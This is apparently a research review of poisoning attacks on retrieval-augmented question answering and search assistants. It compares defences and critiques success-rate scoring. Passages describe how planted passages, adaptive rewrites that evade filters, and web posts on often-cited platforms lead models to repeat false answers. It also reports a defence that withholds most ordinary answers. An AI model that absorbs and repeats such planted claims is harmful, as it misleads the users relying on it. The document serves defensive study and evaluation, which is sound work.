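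The detectors failed because they rely on differences between the retrieved passages. One planted passage stands out from four genuine ones, but five planted passages all score high, and their scores are close together, as in an ordinary search. On HotpotQA, planted passages filled all five places for every question, leaving no genuine text for comparison.

Another detector treats a context as suspicious if the lowest of its five scores is low. With five planted passages, it ranked every attacked context as less suspicious than every clean one, so flagging unusually high minimum scores instead would have separated the two perfectly. Dahal and Xiong did not reverse the rule, because that would have meant fitting the detector to the attack. Even the reversed rule would miss a single planted passage, since the lowest score would then belong to a genuine text. A system could run both checks,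 but a passage that didn't copy the question might escape them.

TrustRAG checks the content of retrieved texts instead of their scores. It groups the texts by their embeddings and removes groups of near-identical texts, which may be several versions of one planted passage. It then has the model compare the remaining texts with its own knowledge. The first step works only if there are at least two planted texts. With Llama 3 8B on HotpotQA, Dahal and Xiong found the target answer in 60 of 100 responses with or without TrustRAG when they planted one passage. When they planted five, TrustRAG cut the number from 96 to 32. These counts understate TrustRAG's effect because they come from text matching, and its answers often mention a false claim in order to reject it.

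In *DenialRAG*, TrustRAG lowered the average success of explicit denials, which name the correct answer and call it wrong, by 32 points, from 76% to 44%. It lowered that of bare assertions by only 3 points, from 53% to 50%. These averages contradict the paper's suggestion that TrustRAG struggles with passages that explain why they disagree with the usual answer. Explicitly denying the correct answer may make the conflict easier for the model to detect.

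### Answering from each passage separately

In a basic system, a single persuasive passage can change how the model treats the other retrieved texts. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024; presented at SaTML 2026) introduces RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer the question from each passage separately and then combining the answers.

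The simplest way to combine them is a vote. Suppose the search returns five passages and every genuine one leads the model to the right answer. Each planted passage takes a place from a genuine one and casts a vote for the false answer:

| Planted passages | Votes for the right answer | Votes for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |

One false passage loses the vote however persuasive it is, because it can't influence the model's answers from the other four. Three false passages win. The example favours the defence because it assumes that several genuine passages contain the answer. If only one does, as was typical for Natural Questions in Zhang, Xin and colleagues' benchmark, the model would abstain on the other genuine passages, and a single false passage would tie the vote at one each.

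Voting works for multiple-choice questions but not for free text, where "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would count as different answers. For free text, RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each separate answer and counts each keyword once per answer. It keeps those that occur at least μ times and asks the model to answer from these keywords alone. The threshold is

μ = min(α · n, β)

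where n is the number of passages on which the model did not abstain, and α and β are settings. A second version combines the answers while the model is writing them. For each new token, it adds up the probabilities that the model assigns when given each passage separately. If the leading token is ahead of the runner-up by more than a margin η, the system uses it, and otherwise it uses the token the model would have chosen without any retrieved text.

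### What the certificate guarantees

RobustRAG's main attraction is that Xiang and colleagues can prove, for some questions, that no attack within certain limits would succeed. In the case of a vote, let k be the number of retrieved passages and k′ the largest number the attacker can plant among them. The k − k′ highest-ranked genuine passages stay in the context whatever the attacker does. If v₁ and v₂ are the votes for the most and second most popular answers among those passages, the outcome is certain when

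v₁ − v₂ > k′

because the attacker can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up. With five passages and one planted, four genuine passages remain, and three votes to none is enough. With three planted, only two genuine passages remain, and their lead can't exceed two. In general, a certificate requires k′ to be less than half of k. With ten retrieved passages, the share of certified questions falls to zero once five of them are planted.

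The proof for keywords follows the same reasoning. Some keywords occur so often in the answers from genuine passages that they always pass the threshold, and others are so rare that the attacker can't lift them over it. The attacker can only affect whether the keywords in between pass, so Xiang and colleagues run the model on every combination of these and score the worst answer. For the token-by-token version, each planted passage can change the gap between two tokens' totals by at most 1, so the leading token is safe if its lead exceeds η + k′.

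Tests of the RobustRAG defence used questions from Natural Questions and RealtimeQA, which covers recent news, with Google Search retrieving ten passages for each question. With Mistral-7B, the keyword version of RobustRAG answered 71% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly when there was no attack, compared with 69% for the basic system. For 38% of the questions, it is proven to answer correctly even if an attacker who knows the model, the defence and the question inserts any one passage. On Natural Questions, this guarantee held for 26% to 36% of the questions, depending on the model and version.

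The other 33% of RealtimeQA questions that RobustRAG answered correctly have no guarantee, though attacks on them may still fail. When Xiang and colleagues planted a PoisonedRAG passage, RobustRAG's accuracy was 72%, and the attack success rate was 15%, compared with 80% in the basic system. RobustRAG kept the rate at or below 15% across both question sets, two open models and two attacks.

RobustRAG's guarantee assumes a known limit on how many planted passages reach the context, but RobustRAG doesn't enforce one. The main proofs also assume that the attacker only adds passages, although the researchers extend them to cover changes to genuine passages. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer. Computing a certificate requires that reference answer and the clean search results, so it measures safety on a test set, and users can't use it to check whether a new answer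 is safe.

RobustRAG made answers 1.16 to 3.65 times slower. Grouping passages gives the model more evidence for each answer but leaves fewer votes. Groups of three eliminated a 7-point accuracy loss in the token-by-token version, but fewer questions had a certificate.

### How isolation fared in later tests

RobustRAG had the lowest average attack success rate of the five defences in *DenialRAG*, and no combination of attack, model and dataset exceeded 44% against it. With RobustRAG, all five attack strategies averaged between 18% and 20%, whereas without a defence the averages ranged from 53% for bare assertion to 76% for explicit denial. This would be expected from isolating passages, because a more persuasive passage still produces only one answer.

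Most of the remaining success was on HotpotQA, where it averaged 30%, compared with 15% on Natural Questions and 11% on MS-MARCO. A model that receives one article at a time can't combine the two that a HotpotQA question typically needs, so fewer genuine passages lead it to the right answer.

Dahal and Xiong found much less protection when they adapted the keyword version to their own system. With one planted passage, the number of responses containing the target answer stayed at 60 of 100 on HotpotQA, because the defence produced as many such responses as it prevented. On Natural Questions, the number fell from 64 to 42. With five planted passages, it fell only from 96 to 91 on HotpotQA and from 92 to 82 on Natural Questions.

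The number of retrieved passages may explain part of this. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3 and retrieved ten passages. Dahal and Xiong retrieved five. With the original settings,

μ = min(0.2 × 5, 3) = 1

so a keyword that occurs in a single answer passes the threshold, and the filter removes nothing. If Dahal and Xiong kept those settings, the final step gave the model the false keyword along with the right one. The length of the saved responses also matters. An early version of their program kept only the first line of each response, and by that count the target answer appeared in 23 HotpotQA responses instead of 60.

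Wei and colleagues tested their own defence, ShieldRAG, against varying numbers of planted documents. They drew the documents at random from three attacks and used a language model to judge the answers. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, with five documents retrieved.

| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Attack success, 1 planted | Attack success, 3 planted | Attack success, 5 planted |
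|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 33% | 64% | 88% |
| RobustRAG | 43% | 22% | 43% | 84% |
| InstructRAG | 22% | 17% | 26% | 60% |
| AstuteRAG | 63% | 11% | 14% | 44% |
| TrustRAG | 57% | 12% | 15% | 21% |
| ShieldRAG | 63% | 9% | 10% | 14% |

RobustRAG lost most of its effect once planted documents could fill the context, as its theory predicts. It also reduced accuracy when there was no attack. With Llama, accuracy fell by 12 points on HotpotQA, 23 on Natural Questions and 13 on MS-MARCO. With GPT-4o on HotpotQA, it fell from 81% to 43%. Xiang and colleagues reported almost no loss in most of their question-answering tests, but they used different questions, twice as many passages and no questions that require two articles, the type least suited to isolation.

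Liang and colleagues describe IRAG as a method for image collections that isolates the retrieved image-text entries to limit the influence of false text. Isolation can do little in systems like theirs, which pass only one picture to the model, because there are no other entries to counter a false one.

### Checking against the model's own knowledge

Planted documents can outnumber genuine ones, but they don't change what the model learned in training. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG are designed to make the model evaluate the retrieved texts more critically.

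InstructRAG gives the model worked examples that explain which documents support an answer and which are irrelevant or misleading. *DenialRAG* tested a version that also adds sceptical instructions to the prompt. Average attack success fell from 73% to 20% with GPT-5.2 but only from 74% to 70% with Mistral-7B. Small models seem unable to act on such advice. When Dahal and Xiong told Llama 3 8B to be cautious about unreliable evidence, the number of responses containing the target answer rose from 60 to 72 on HotpotQA and from 64 to 70 on Natural Questions.

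InstructRAG's effect on accuracy also depended on the model. Wei and colleagues found that, without an attack, it lowered Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions from 79% to 26% but raised GPT-4o's from 82% to 87%. InstructRAG's fairly low attack success rates with Llama are therefore misleading, because the model also gave few correct answers.

AstuteRAG has the model write down what it knows about the question. It then merges this with the retrieved texts, labels the source of each piece, groups the pieces that agree and asks the model to choose the most reliable answer. This held every attack in *DenialRAG* to a success rate of 12% or less with GPT-5.2, but explicit denial still succeeded on 86% of HotpotQA questions with Mistral-7B.

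Model strength doesn't fully explain these results. AstuteRAG cut average attack success only from 46% to 43% on DeepSeek-V4-flash and from 69% to 58% on GPT-5-mini, while InstructRAG cut it to about 20% on both. A developer therefore can't assume that a defence that works on one model will work on another, even one from the same company.

*DenialRAG* doesn't report accuracy on unattacked questions for any of the defences. Wei and colleagues do, and AstuteRAG reduced it only slightly in their tests. But their questions can't show the main drawback of this approach, because GPT-4o could answer most of them without retrieval. It got 82% right on HotpotQA, 90% on Natural Questions and 94% on MS-MARCO, compared with 81%, 82% and 91% for the basic system with a clean corpus. Discarding every retrieved document would therefore have raised accuracy on all three datasets while preventing planted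 documents from having any effect.

The main drawback, the loss of genuine updates, would appear on questions that the model can't answer without retrieval. The RealtimeQA tests of RobustRAG come closer to this situation, since Llama 2 answered 2% of those questions correctly without retrieval. With the keyword version of RobustRAG, it answered 64% correctly.

### Searching again for each possible answer

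ShieldRAG combines several of these ideas. It first discards retrieved documents that share unusually few or unusually many words with the question, because heavy overlap may mean someone copied the question into the text. The model then answers the question using each remaining document separately. ShieldRAG uses each candidate answer to write a new search query, rather than counting votes. It retrieves more documents with these queries, excluding those that produced the candidates. The model removes unsupported claims from the new evidence, writes out relevant information from its training, and answers using both.

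The second search can bring in genuine documents that the planted ones had pushed out of the first. With five planted documents per question on Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave the target answer 5% of the time. This rate rose to 22% when Wei and colleagues replaced the separate queries with one query based on a single combined answer, to 19% when they let the search return the same documents again, and to 14% when they left out the model's written knowledge. It rose to 12% without the word-overlap filter and to 10% without the step that removes unsupported claims.

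Excluding the documents returned by the first search is especially effective in this experiment because that search returned five documents and the attacker planted at most five. Even so, at least one planted document appeared in the second round for 58% of the questions. An attacker who planted more than five would have more left for that round, so the low success rates may not hold for larger attacks.

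Wei and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the word-overlap filter and has GPT-4o rewrite the planted documents until their word overlap looks ordinary. On HotpotQA, this raised the attack success rate from 20% to 27% and lowered accuracy from 56% to 51%. The number of planted documents that passed the first filter rose from about one per question to more than two, so the later stages offset much of the increase. This attacker adapted to only one of ShieldRAG's stages.

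ShieldRAG had the best accuracy of the defences in nearly all of Wei and colleagues' tests, but it needs far more computation than a basic system. If all five documents pass the first filter, ShieldRAG calls the model 13 times, while a basic system calls it once. Five of those calls produce candidate answers, five produce new queries, and the other three clean the evidence, draw out information the model learned in training, and compose the final answer.

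### Tracing a false answer to its source

When prevention fails, an operator can still try to find and delete the planted text. Dahal and Xiong describe two methods for this. RAGOrigin estimates how responsible each text in the corpus is for a misleading answer, and TRACE looks for planted texts by measuring how strongly individual tokens influence the answer.

Dahal and Xiong's removal tests suggest why tracing a false answer to its source is difficult. In almost every successful attack, at least one planted passage could produce the false answer alone. If several of the five planted passages can do so, removing them one at a time may not change the answer, because the others still support it. Giving the model each passage separately would show which ones support the false answer. The operator would still need to know that the answer is false, usually because a user has noticed the mistake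 or someone has checked the answer against another source.

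## Do published success rates measure what they appear to measure?

Researchers often have hundreds of responses to score, and most rely on string matching, which counts an attack as successful if the response contains the target answer, even if the response rejects it. If the target answer is 24, "some sources list 24 episodes, but there were 23" counts as a success.

### Mentioning and endorsing

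Dahal and Xiong scored the same responses in two ways, first by string match and then with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The judge received the question, the target answer, the accepted correct answers and the response, but no information about the attack or the defence. It decided whether the response endorsed the target answer, and could reply "uncertain". Each cell in the table shows how many of 100 responses contained the target answer, how many endorsed it according to the judge, and how many the judge was uncertain about.

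| Questions and planted passages | No defence | RobustRAG, keyword version | Cautious prompt | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 1 passage | 60 / 35 / 9 | 60 / 34 / 13 | 72 / 61 / 10 | 60 / 11 / 10 |
| HotpotQA, 5 passages | 96 / 77 / 10 | 91 / 58 / 17 | 94 / 76 / 19 | 32 / 9 / 6 |
| Natural Questions, 1 passage | 64 / 42 / 11 | 42 / 20 / 13 | 70 / 55 / 13 | 46 / 7 / 11 |
| Natural Questions, 5 passages | 92 / 59 / 25 | 82 / 47 / 13 | 92 / 65 / 29 | 14 / 2 / 9 |

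With one planted passage on HotpotQA, the attack succeeded 60 times by string match and 35 times by endorsement, meaning that the response endorsed the false answer. The TrustRAG defence left the string-match count at 60 but cut the endorsement count to 11. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded slightly less often against RobustRAG than against TrustRAG by string match (42 against 46), but clearly more often by endorsement (20 against 7). TrustRAG would still do better by endorsement if all of its responses that the judge was uncertain about were counted as endorsing the false answer and none of RobustRAG's were.

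String matching can also understate harm. Telling the model to be cautious raised the number of matches on HotpotQA by 12 but the number of endorsements by 26. No single correction factor would work, because the share of matches that are real endorsements varies widely. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, that share was about 58% without a defence, 85% with the cautious prompt and 18% with TrustRAG. TrustRAG's responses are long, with a median of about 170 words on unattacked questions, which gives the model more room to discuss an answer it rejects.

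The original PoisonedRAG experiments had found much closer agreement between string matching and human judgment. The researchers themselves read the responses to the Natural Questions items for five generators and two versions of the attack. The average success rate was 95.8% by string matching and 93.0% by human reading, and the largest gap in the ten comparisons was 8 percentage points.

One likely reason for the difference is that those systems had instructions to answer briefly, and a one-name response can hardly mention an answer without endorsing it. The generator also usually received five false passages and no genuine one, so it had little evidence for any other answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because Dahal and Xiong found a gap of 33 points on Natural Questions even with five planted passages. But the judge was uncertain about 25 of those responses. If all 25 endorsed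 the target answer, the gap would shrink to 8 points, the same as the largest gap in the human check.

Dahal and Xiong checked the judge against 100 responses that they had labelled by hand, without knowing which system had produced them. They deliberately included many difficult cases. Of the 95 responses that had a target answer, the judge gave no definite verdict on 26, and its verdict matched the human label on 64 of the other 69. It was less reliable on whether a response was correct, matching the human label in 50 of 68 definite cases. It also gave no definite verdict on whether TrustRAG's response was correct for 147 of 200 unattacked HotpotQA questions, so TrustRAG may have avoided false answers partly by giving vague ones.

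Scoring could also distort comparisons between attacks. *DenialRAG* uses string matching, although its passages name both the correct and the false answer. A response that discusses both and supports the correct one still contains the false answer, so it counts as a successful attack. A passage that only asserts the false answer gives the generator less reason to discuss it, so explicit denial's lead over bare assertion might shrink if a judge scored the responses.

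### Prevented and introduced answers

A defence changes responses in both directions, and a count of the attacks it stopped covers only one of them. Dahal and Xiong therefore ran every question under four conditions, with a clean or poisoned corpus and with or without the defence, and kept everything else the same. For TrustRAG on HotpotQA with one planted passage, these are the numbers of responses out of 100 that contained the target answer:

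| | No defence | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Clean corpus | 17 | 29 |
| Poisoned corpus | 60 | 60 |

The two 60s are not the same 60 questions. TrustRAG removed the target answer from 20 responses and introduced it into 20 others. With P for the number prevented and J for the number introduced, the net reduction is

N = P − J = 20 − 20 = 0

An evaluation that counted only prevented attacks would credit TrustRAG with stopping 20 of 60, or a third.

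The clean corpus provides a second check. There, TrustRAG raised the number of matches by H = 29 − 17 = 12. One might instead measure how far a defence narrows the gap between the poisoned and clean corpora:

(60 − 17) − (60 − 29) = 43 − 31 = 12

The apparent improvement of 12 responses comes entirely from extra matches on the clean corpus. Dahal and Xiong therefore recommend reporting the separate figures alongside any combined figure.

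They then read all 40 pairs of responses in which the match had appeared or disappeared with TrustRAG. In 16 of the 20 pairs where it disappeared, the undefended response had endorsed the false answer and the defended one did not. The reverse was true in only 6 of the 20 pairs where it appeared. In the other 14, TrustRAG's response mentioned the false answer but questioned or rejected it. By this count, TrustRAG prevented ten more endorsements than it introduced.

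The judge's figures imply a larger reduction of 24, from 35 to 11. The manual review could have missed part of this reduction because it covered only responses whose string-match result changed. Another 40 questions produced a match both with and without TrustRAG, and some of those responses may have changed from endorsing the false answer to rejecting it.

The undefended figure of 60 is also too high. With no defence, 17 responses contained the target answer before any poisoning, including the responses to 14 of those 60 questions. For 45 of the other 46, the match disappeared when the researchers removed the planted passage and ran the generator again.

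Some matches on a clean corpus result from the form of the question. If a user asks which of two people was born first, a correct response may well name both and so include the target answer. Short target answers can also occur inside other words. Dahal and Xiong's program ignores capitalization and word boundaries, so if the target answer is "no", it finds a match in "I don't know".

### Which questions enter the count

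The success rate also depends on which questions researchers choose. The original PoisonedRAG experiments kept every question drawn, including the 30% of Natural Questions items that the system got wrong without an attack. Later studies often select questions based on whether the model or the system can answer them, which can raise or lower the rate depending on the criterion.

Ha and colleagues tested only questions that both of their models answered wrongly without retrieval, which excluded nearly half of the 229 questions from MultimodalQA and half of the 2,511 from WebQA. This choice makes sense for a study of retrieval, but it probably raises the success rate, because it removes the questions that a model might still answer correctly from its own knowledge despite a false entry.

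Excluding some questions may have raised Ha and colleagues' success rates only modestly. In Liang and colleagues' tests, edited pictures succeeded about 77% of the time when the generator didn't know the right answer and about 62% when it did. If knowledge protected Ha and colleagues' generator to the same degree, their most successful attack, at 56.8%, would have succeeded on about 46% of the excluded questions and 52% of all 229.

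*DenialRAG* tests only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack, so it counts a success only when the attack replaces a correct answer, not when the system was already wrong. This restriction also removes many questions for which the model has neither the knowledge nor the evidence to resist the attack, so the published rates are probably lower than they would be for all questions.

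Liang and colleagues count only the 4,416 of 6,046 pictures that passed their automatic check, so their rates overstate how many of the original questions a single attempt would affect. If every rejected picture counted as a failure, the end-to-end success rates of 40% to 65% would fall to about 29% to 48%.

That correction is slightly too large, because some rejected pictures would have worked. In a separate test, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 all 180 pictures from one batch, including the 46 that had failed the check. The target answer appeared for 60.0% of all 180 and for 73.9% of the 134 accepted pictures, so about 20% of the rejected pictures succeeded. The published rate is more relevant to a patient attacker, who could also check the pictures before planting any and try again after a failure.

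Gemma 4 both checked the pictures and later judged the answers, so it could wrongly count the same detail as evidence of the target answer at both stages. However, its judgments of the answers agreed well with human ones, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). For the picture check, kappa was 0.73.

A master's thesis by He (2026), *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, counted questions for which no planted text could be produced as failed attacks, rather than leaving them out. The target was a system that answers questions about UK building regulations. One method could not produce a planted text for 7 of the 150 questions. Its success rate was 22 of 150, or 14.7%, and excluding those 7 questions would have raised it to 15.4%.

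### How precise the rates are

Even with perfect scoring, a rate from a small sample is only an estimate. A common way to express the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval. For a success rate p on n questions, its two ends are

[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. If the questions are a random sample of similar ones, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

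Ha and colleagues' 56.8% success rate comes from 71 successes on 125 questions, so its 95% confidence interval is about 48% to 65%. They measured 55.2% with a different generator, but that is only two fewer successes, which is little evidence of which generator is easier to mislead. The 56.8% is also the highest of 12 targeted results on that dataset, and the highest of several noisy results tends to overstate the true rate.

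Liu and colleagues' 98% success rate for copied photographs on InfoSeek corresponds to 49 successes on 50 questions, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 90% to 99.6%. The Wilson interval is better for rates near 0 or 100% than the simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), which would put the upper end here at 102%.

With 100 questions, as in each cell of the *DenialRAG* comparison, a measured rate of 50% has a confidence interval of about 40% to 60%. When two attacks target the same questions, the difference between them can be estimated more precisely than this suggests by counting the questions on which only one succeeded. But questions are not always independent. Dahal and Xiong used questions that share planted passages in groups of ten, so they resampled whole groups to calculate their intervals. They measured no net reduction in matches from TrustRAG on HotpotQA, with an interval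 from 12 more matches to 13 fewer.

These intervals may leave out variation between runs, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. In He's thesis, an undefended system answered the same 72 attacked questions three times, and its accuracy ranged from 38.9% to 47.2%. Most studies use a single run per setting, so a difference of a few points may not recur. A larger sample also doesn't fix biased scoring or question selection, because those errors don't shrink as questions are added.

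### Refusals that look like protection

A system that refuses to answer can't give the target answer, so a defence can cut the attack success rate to zero by blocking nearly everything. The thesis measured this in a system that searches both text and a knowledge graph, a network of facts that a language model has extracted from the documents. For each question, the attack planted five passages aimed at the graph.

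One defence, a source filter, lowers the rank of text from documents that are not on an approved list. Another, an answer check, uses a second model to compare each sentence of the answer with its cited evidence and withholds the answer unless the evidence supports it. The table sorts responses to attacked questions into four outcomes and also gives accuracy on unattacked questions.

| Defence | Correct | Target answer | Otherwise wrong or incomplete | Refused | Correct on unattacked questions |
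|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 0% | 89.7% |
| Source filter | 85.6% | 2.3% | 12.0% | 0% | 92.3% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 4.6% | 18.5% | 72.2% | 15.4% |
| Both | 19.4% | 0% | 3.7% | 76.9% | 32.1% |

Using both defences together gave the lowest attack success rate, zero, but the system then correctly answered fewer than half as many attacked questions as it did with no defence. Its accuracy on only the questions it agreed to answer would not show this drop, because it was 84.0%.

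The answer check also failed to detect the false statements. It withheld answers because it couldn't confirm them, and never reported that the evidence contradicted one. For a question about a fire escape, withholding an answer is safer than giving a false number. But the check also withheld answers to most ordinary questions, which makes a system of little use.

The source filter did little harm to normal performance in the test, but every genuine document was on the approved list, so the filter had none to remove.

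### Harm that the rate leaves out

The thesis scores attacks more strictly than most studies. An attack succeeds only if the response contains the false value, omits every required true value and isn't a refusal. By this rule, five planted passages aimed at the text search succeeded on 33 of 150 questions (22%). But the true value was missing from about 60% of the responses. Before the attack, the system failed to give a fully correct answer only about 12% of the time, so the poisoning caused most of these losses. The 22% success rate excludes many of these failures, even though a user who needs the right width for a staircase is badly served by any wrong number, whether or not the attacker chose it.

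The strict rule can also miss attacks that achieve what the attacker wants. In three further cases, the planted text was a notice of an invented 2026 amendment. All 18 responses repeated the false value and said it had replaced the old one, but none counted as a success because they also gave the true value as the earlier rule. The scoring program marked ten of them as fully correct. One response gave the true minimum width of an escape stair, 800 mm, and then told the user that 900 mm now applied. A simple string match would have counted these responses as successes, but it also counts responses that reject the false value. Telling these two kinds of response apart requires a judge that considers which value the response tells the user to apply.

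Success rates also count all successful attacks equally, though some do more harm than others. An invented rule that requires a wider staircase may waste money, while one that lowers the required barrier at the edge of a roof from 1,100 mm to 1,000 mm could contribute to a fall. In a test by He that used both a stricter and a laxer false value for each of 127 questions, both kinds succeeded 18.1% of the time.

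The thesis also weighted each question from 1 to 3 by its importance to safety. Weighting the errors this way changed the average error rate by only half a percentage point, but the test was weak because 93 of the 150 questions had the highest weight, which left little room for a difference. The weights were also unreliable, since a second, blind rating matched the first on only 91 questions, with a kappa of 0.23.

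A false answer can also do more harm if it sounds confident, because a hesitant one may prompt the user to check. In a separate run, the model rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. On the clean corpus, 91.4% of the answers it rated 5 were correct. When half of the questions were under attack, that share fell to 61.6%, yet the model still gave a 5 to three-quarters of its answers.

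## What is known about planted content in search assistants used by the public?

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity search the live web, where nobody can insert an entry directly into the corpus as laboratory studies do. An attacker has to publish a page on a site whose moderators leave it up. A search engine then has to index the page, and the page has to outrank established sources when someone asks the question. The retrieval term in the earlier identity therefore becomes a product:

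P(retrieved) = P(published) × P(indexed | published) × P(returned | indexed)

Laboratory studies set the first two factors to 1, and experiments on live assistants have begun to measure them.

### From a public post to an answer

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, studied ten search assistants, four aimed mainly at English speakers and six at Chinese speakers. They asked each one 120 questions and recorded the sources it cited. Each assistant's 20 most-cited sites supplied between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations. On average, about eight of an assistant's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish.

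The researchers then tried to register and post on 22 publishing platforms. Fifteen had low or medium barriers to registering and posting, and 18 platforms made posts public within minutes or with no visible delay. The test posts were harmless, so moderators might stop a larger share of an attacker's posts.

The main experiment involved publishing 27 articles about three topics: an invented concept, an invented product and an existing debate about technology. Each article contained made-up phrases or figures, called markers, that reveal where an answer got its material. Over the first week, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated a marker.

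The invented concept had the largest effect, and eight of the ten assistants cited it. The table covers only answers from the first day each assistant cited it.

| Assistant | Answers counted | Cited an article | Repeated a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Grok | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Doubao | 35 | 86% | 66% |
| Kimi | 20 | 65% | 50% |
| Wenxin | 25 | 64% | 48% |
| Google AI | 33 | 45% | 6% |
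| Perplexity | 35 | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 35% | 10% |

Starting the count at the first citation raises the rates, because it excludes answers given before that citation and all answers from assistants that never cited the article. Counted this way, the articles on the existing debate had a citation rate of 18.8%. If the 1,004 answers were divided about equally among the topics, the rate over all answers was about 5% for the debate, 9% for the invented product and 39% for the invented concept. Existing coverage of the debate probably made assistants less likely to cite the planted articles, although the topics also differed in other ways.

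The choice of platform mattered more than the number of posts. In each of five matched comparisons, an article on a frequently cited platform showed up in answers before its counterpart on a rarely cited one. The most successful of the rarely cited platforms needed 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted site produced no citations within a week.

Among the assistants that cited the articles, the delay before citing them ranged from 24 hours to more than five days. Doubao cited the invented concept on day 1, while citations by ChatGPT and Wenxin built up more slowly, on days 3 to 5. The researchers deleted all the articles after the measurements on day 11, but Doubao was still citing them when the experiment ended on day 15. Nobody measured how long the effect would have lasted if the articles had stayed online.

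Liu, Hong and colleagues also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented research topic. The firm published 13 posts within 28 minutes, and an hour later Doubao cited one of them and repeated its markers. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed. The researchers reported their findings to the operators of all ten assistants. The operators of Doubao, Qwen, Kimi, ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google AI acknowledged the report and said they would consider it in future product work.

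*GEOHunter* (2026) maps an existing network that publishes articles to influence AI answers, then traces those articles into the references and text of the answers. Most earlier audits started from the answers and could not tell who had produced the cited pages.

### Questions with few reliable pages

A data void is a search term or question on which little or no reliable material exists. Data voids favour an attacker at every stage. A planted page has few genuine pages to outrank, as in a laboratory corpus that barely covers the subject. If the search returns the planted page, the generator has no better evidence in its context and probably learned nothing about the subject in training. Defences that compare or count independent sources are also less effective because few such sources exist.

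Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested planted content on the live web in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They invented 56 claims, such as a safety reason for painting all small aircraft red, and published one page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, collecting 504 answers. Google had indexed the pages on the more visible sites within 48 hours, but the researchers waited until day 25, when the answers had become fairly stable.

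They counted an attack as successful if the answer used the page's content, cited it or merely listed a link to it. By this rule, 31% of the attacks succeeded. The rate depended heavily on where the page was:

| Site hosting the page | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established site | 38% | 78% | 52% |
| New site, address submitted to Google | 43% | 14% | 30% |
| New site, left for search engines to find | 0% | 0% | 0% |

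Both kinds of new site used the same hosting service and differed mainly in whether the researchers had submitted the pages to Google. The pages in the last row therefore probably failed because they were not indexed. The claims also differed from row to row, so the smaller differences in the table may have other causes.

The 31% includes answers that warned the user. Of the 149 answers that used or cited a planted page, 40 expressed some doubt about it. The other 109 (22% of all 504 answers) presented the material without a warning. Answers to sceptical questions used or cited a planted page almost as often as answers to neutral ones (28% compared with 31%). When they did, they were more likely to include a warning (41% compared with 16%).

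Pages that attached a claim to a recent event succeeded most often, and pages that supported a conspiracy theory succeeded least often. Guerra and colleagues suggest that search engines favour recent material and that loaded questions may trigger safeguards. However, one page that attached its claim to a heavily covered news story succeeded in only one of nine answers.

These experiments show that a planted page can supply an answer where none existed. They provide much less evidence about whether one can replace a well-known fact, which is what most laboratory attacks try to do. The attack also works only if the user asks about the invented subject. Guerra and colleagues assume that someone has already encouraged the user to look it up, for instance in an online forum, and they didn't measure how often such encouragement works.

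Data voids also exist around real subjects. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked AI assistants about 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky shopping sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. The problem was worst for small brands. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it and 9% warned against it. The test doesn't show whether anyone had built those sites to target AI assistants.

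### Two audits of the same propaganda network

The best-known case of suspected large-scale planting is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. In March 2025, NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh et al., 2025, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review) found a rate of 5% the following month.

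| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 15 false claims, each in three styles | 13 questions |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counts as repeating a claim | stating it, even with a caution | confirming it |
| Answers that repeated a claim | 34% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to the network | 12% | 8% |

The two audits agree much more closely on how often the network's pages appeared than on how often chatbots repeated a claim, so most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in their questions and scoring.

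NewsGuard used neutral prompts, prompts that assumed the claim was true, and prompts designed to produce misinformation. For example, it asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, which he had not done. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), records no links to Pravda domains in the answers.

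Wording can't explain the whole gap, because NewsGuard also asked neutrally whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, and four chatbots said they had. NewsGuard's report doesn't break down its rate by question style, so readers can't calculate the rate for neutral questions alone. Scoring also widens the gap, because NewsGuard counts an answer that repeats a claim with a caution as misinformation, while Alyukov and colleagues don't necessarily count it as support.

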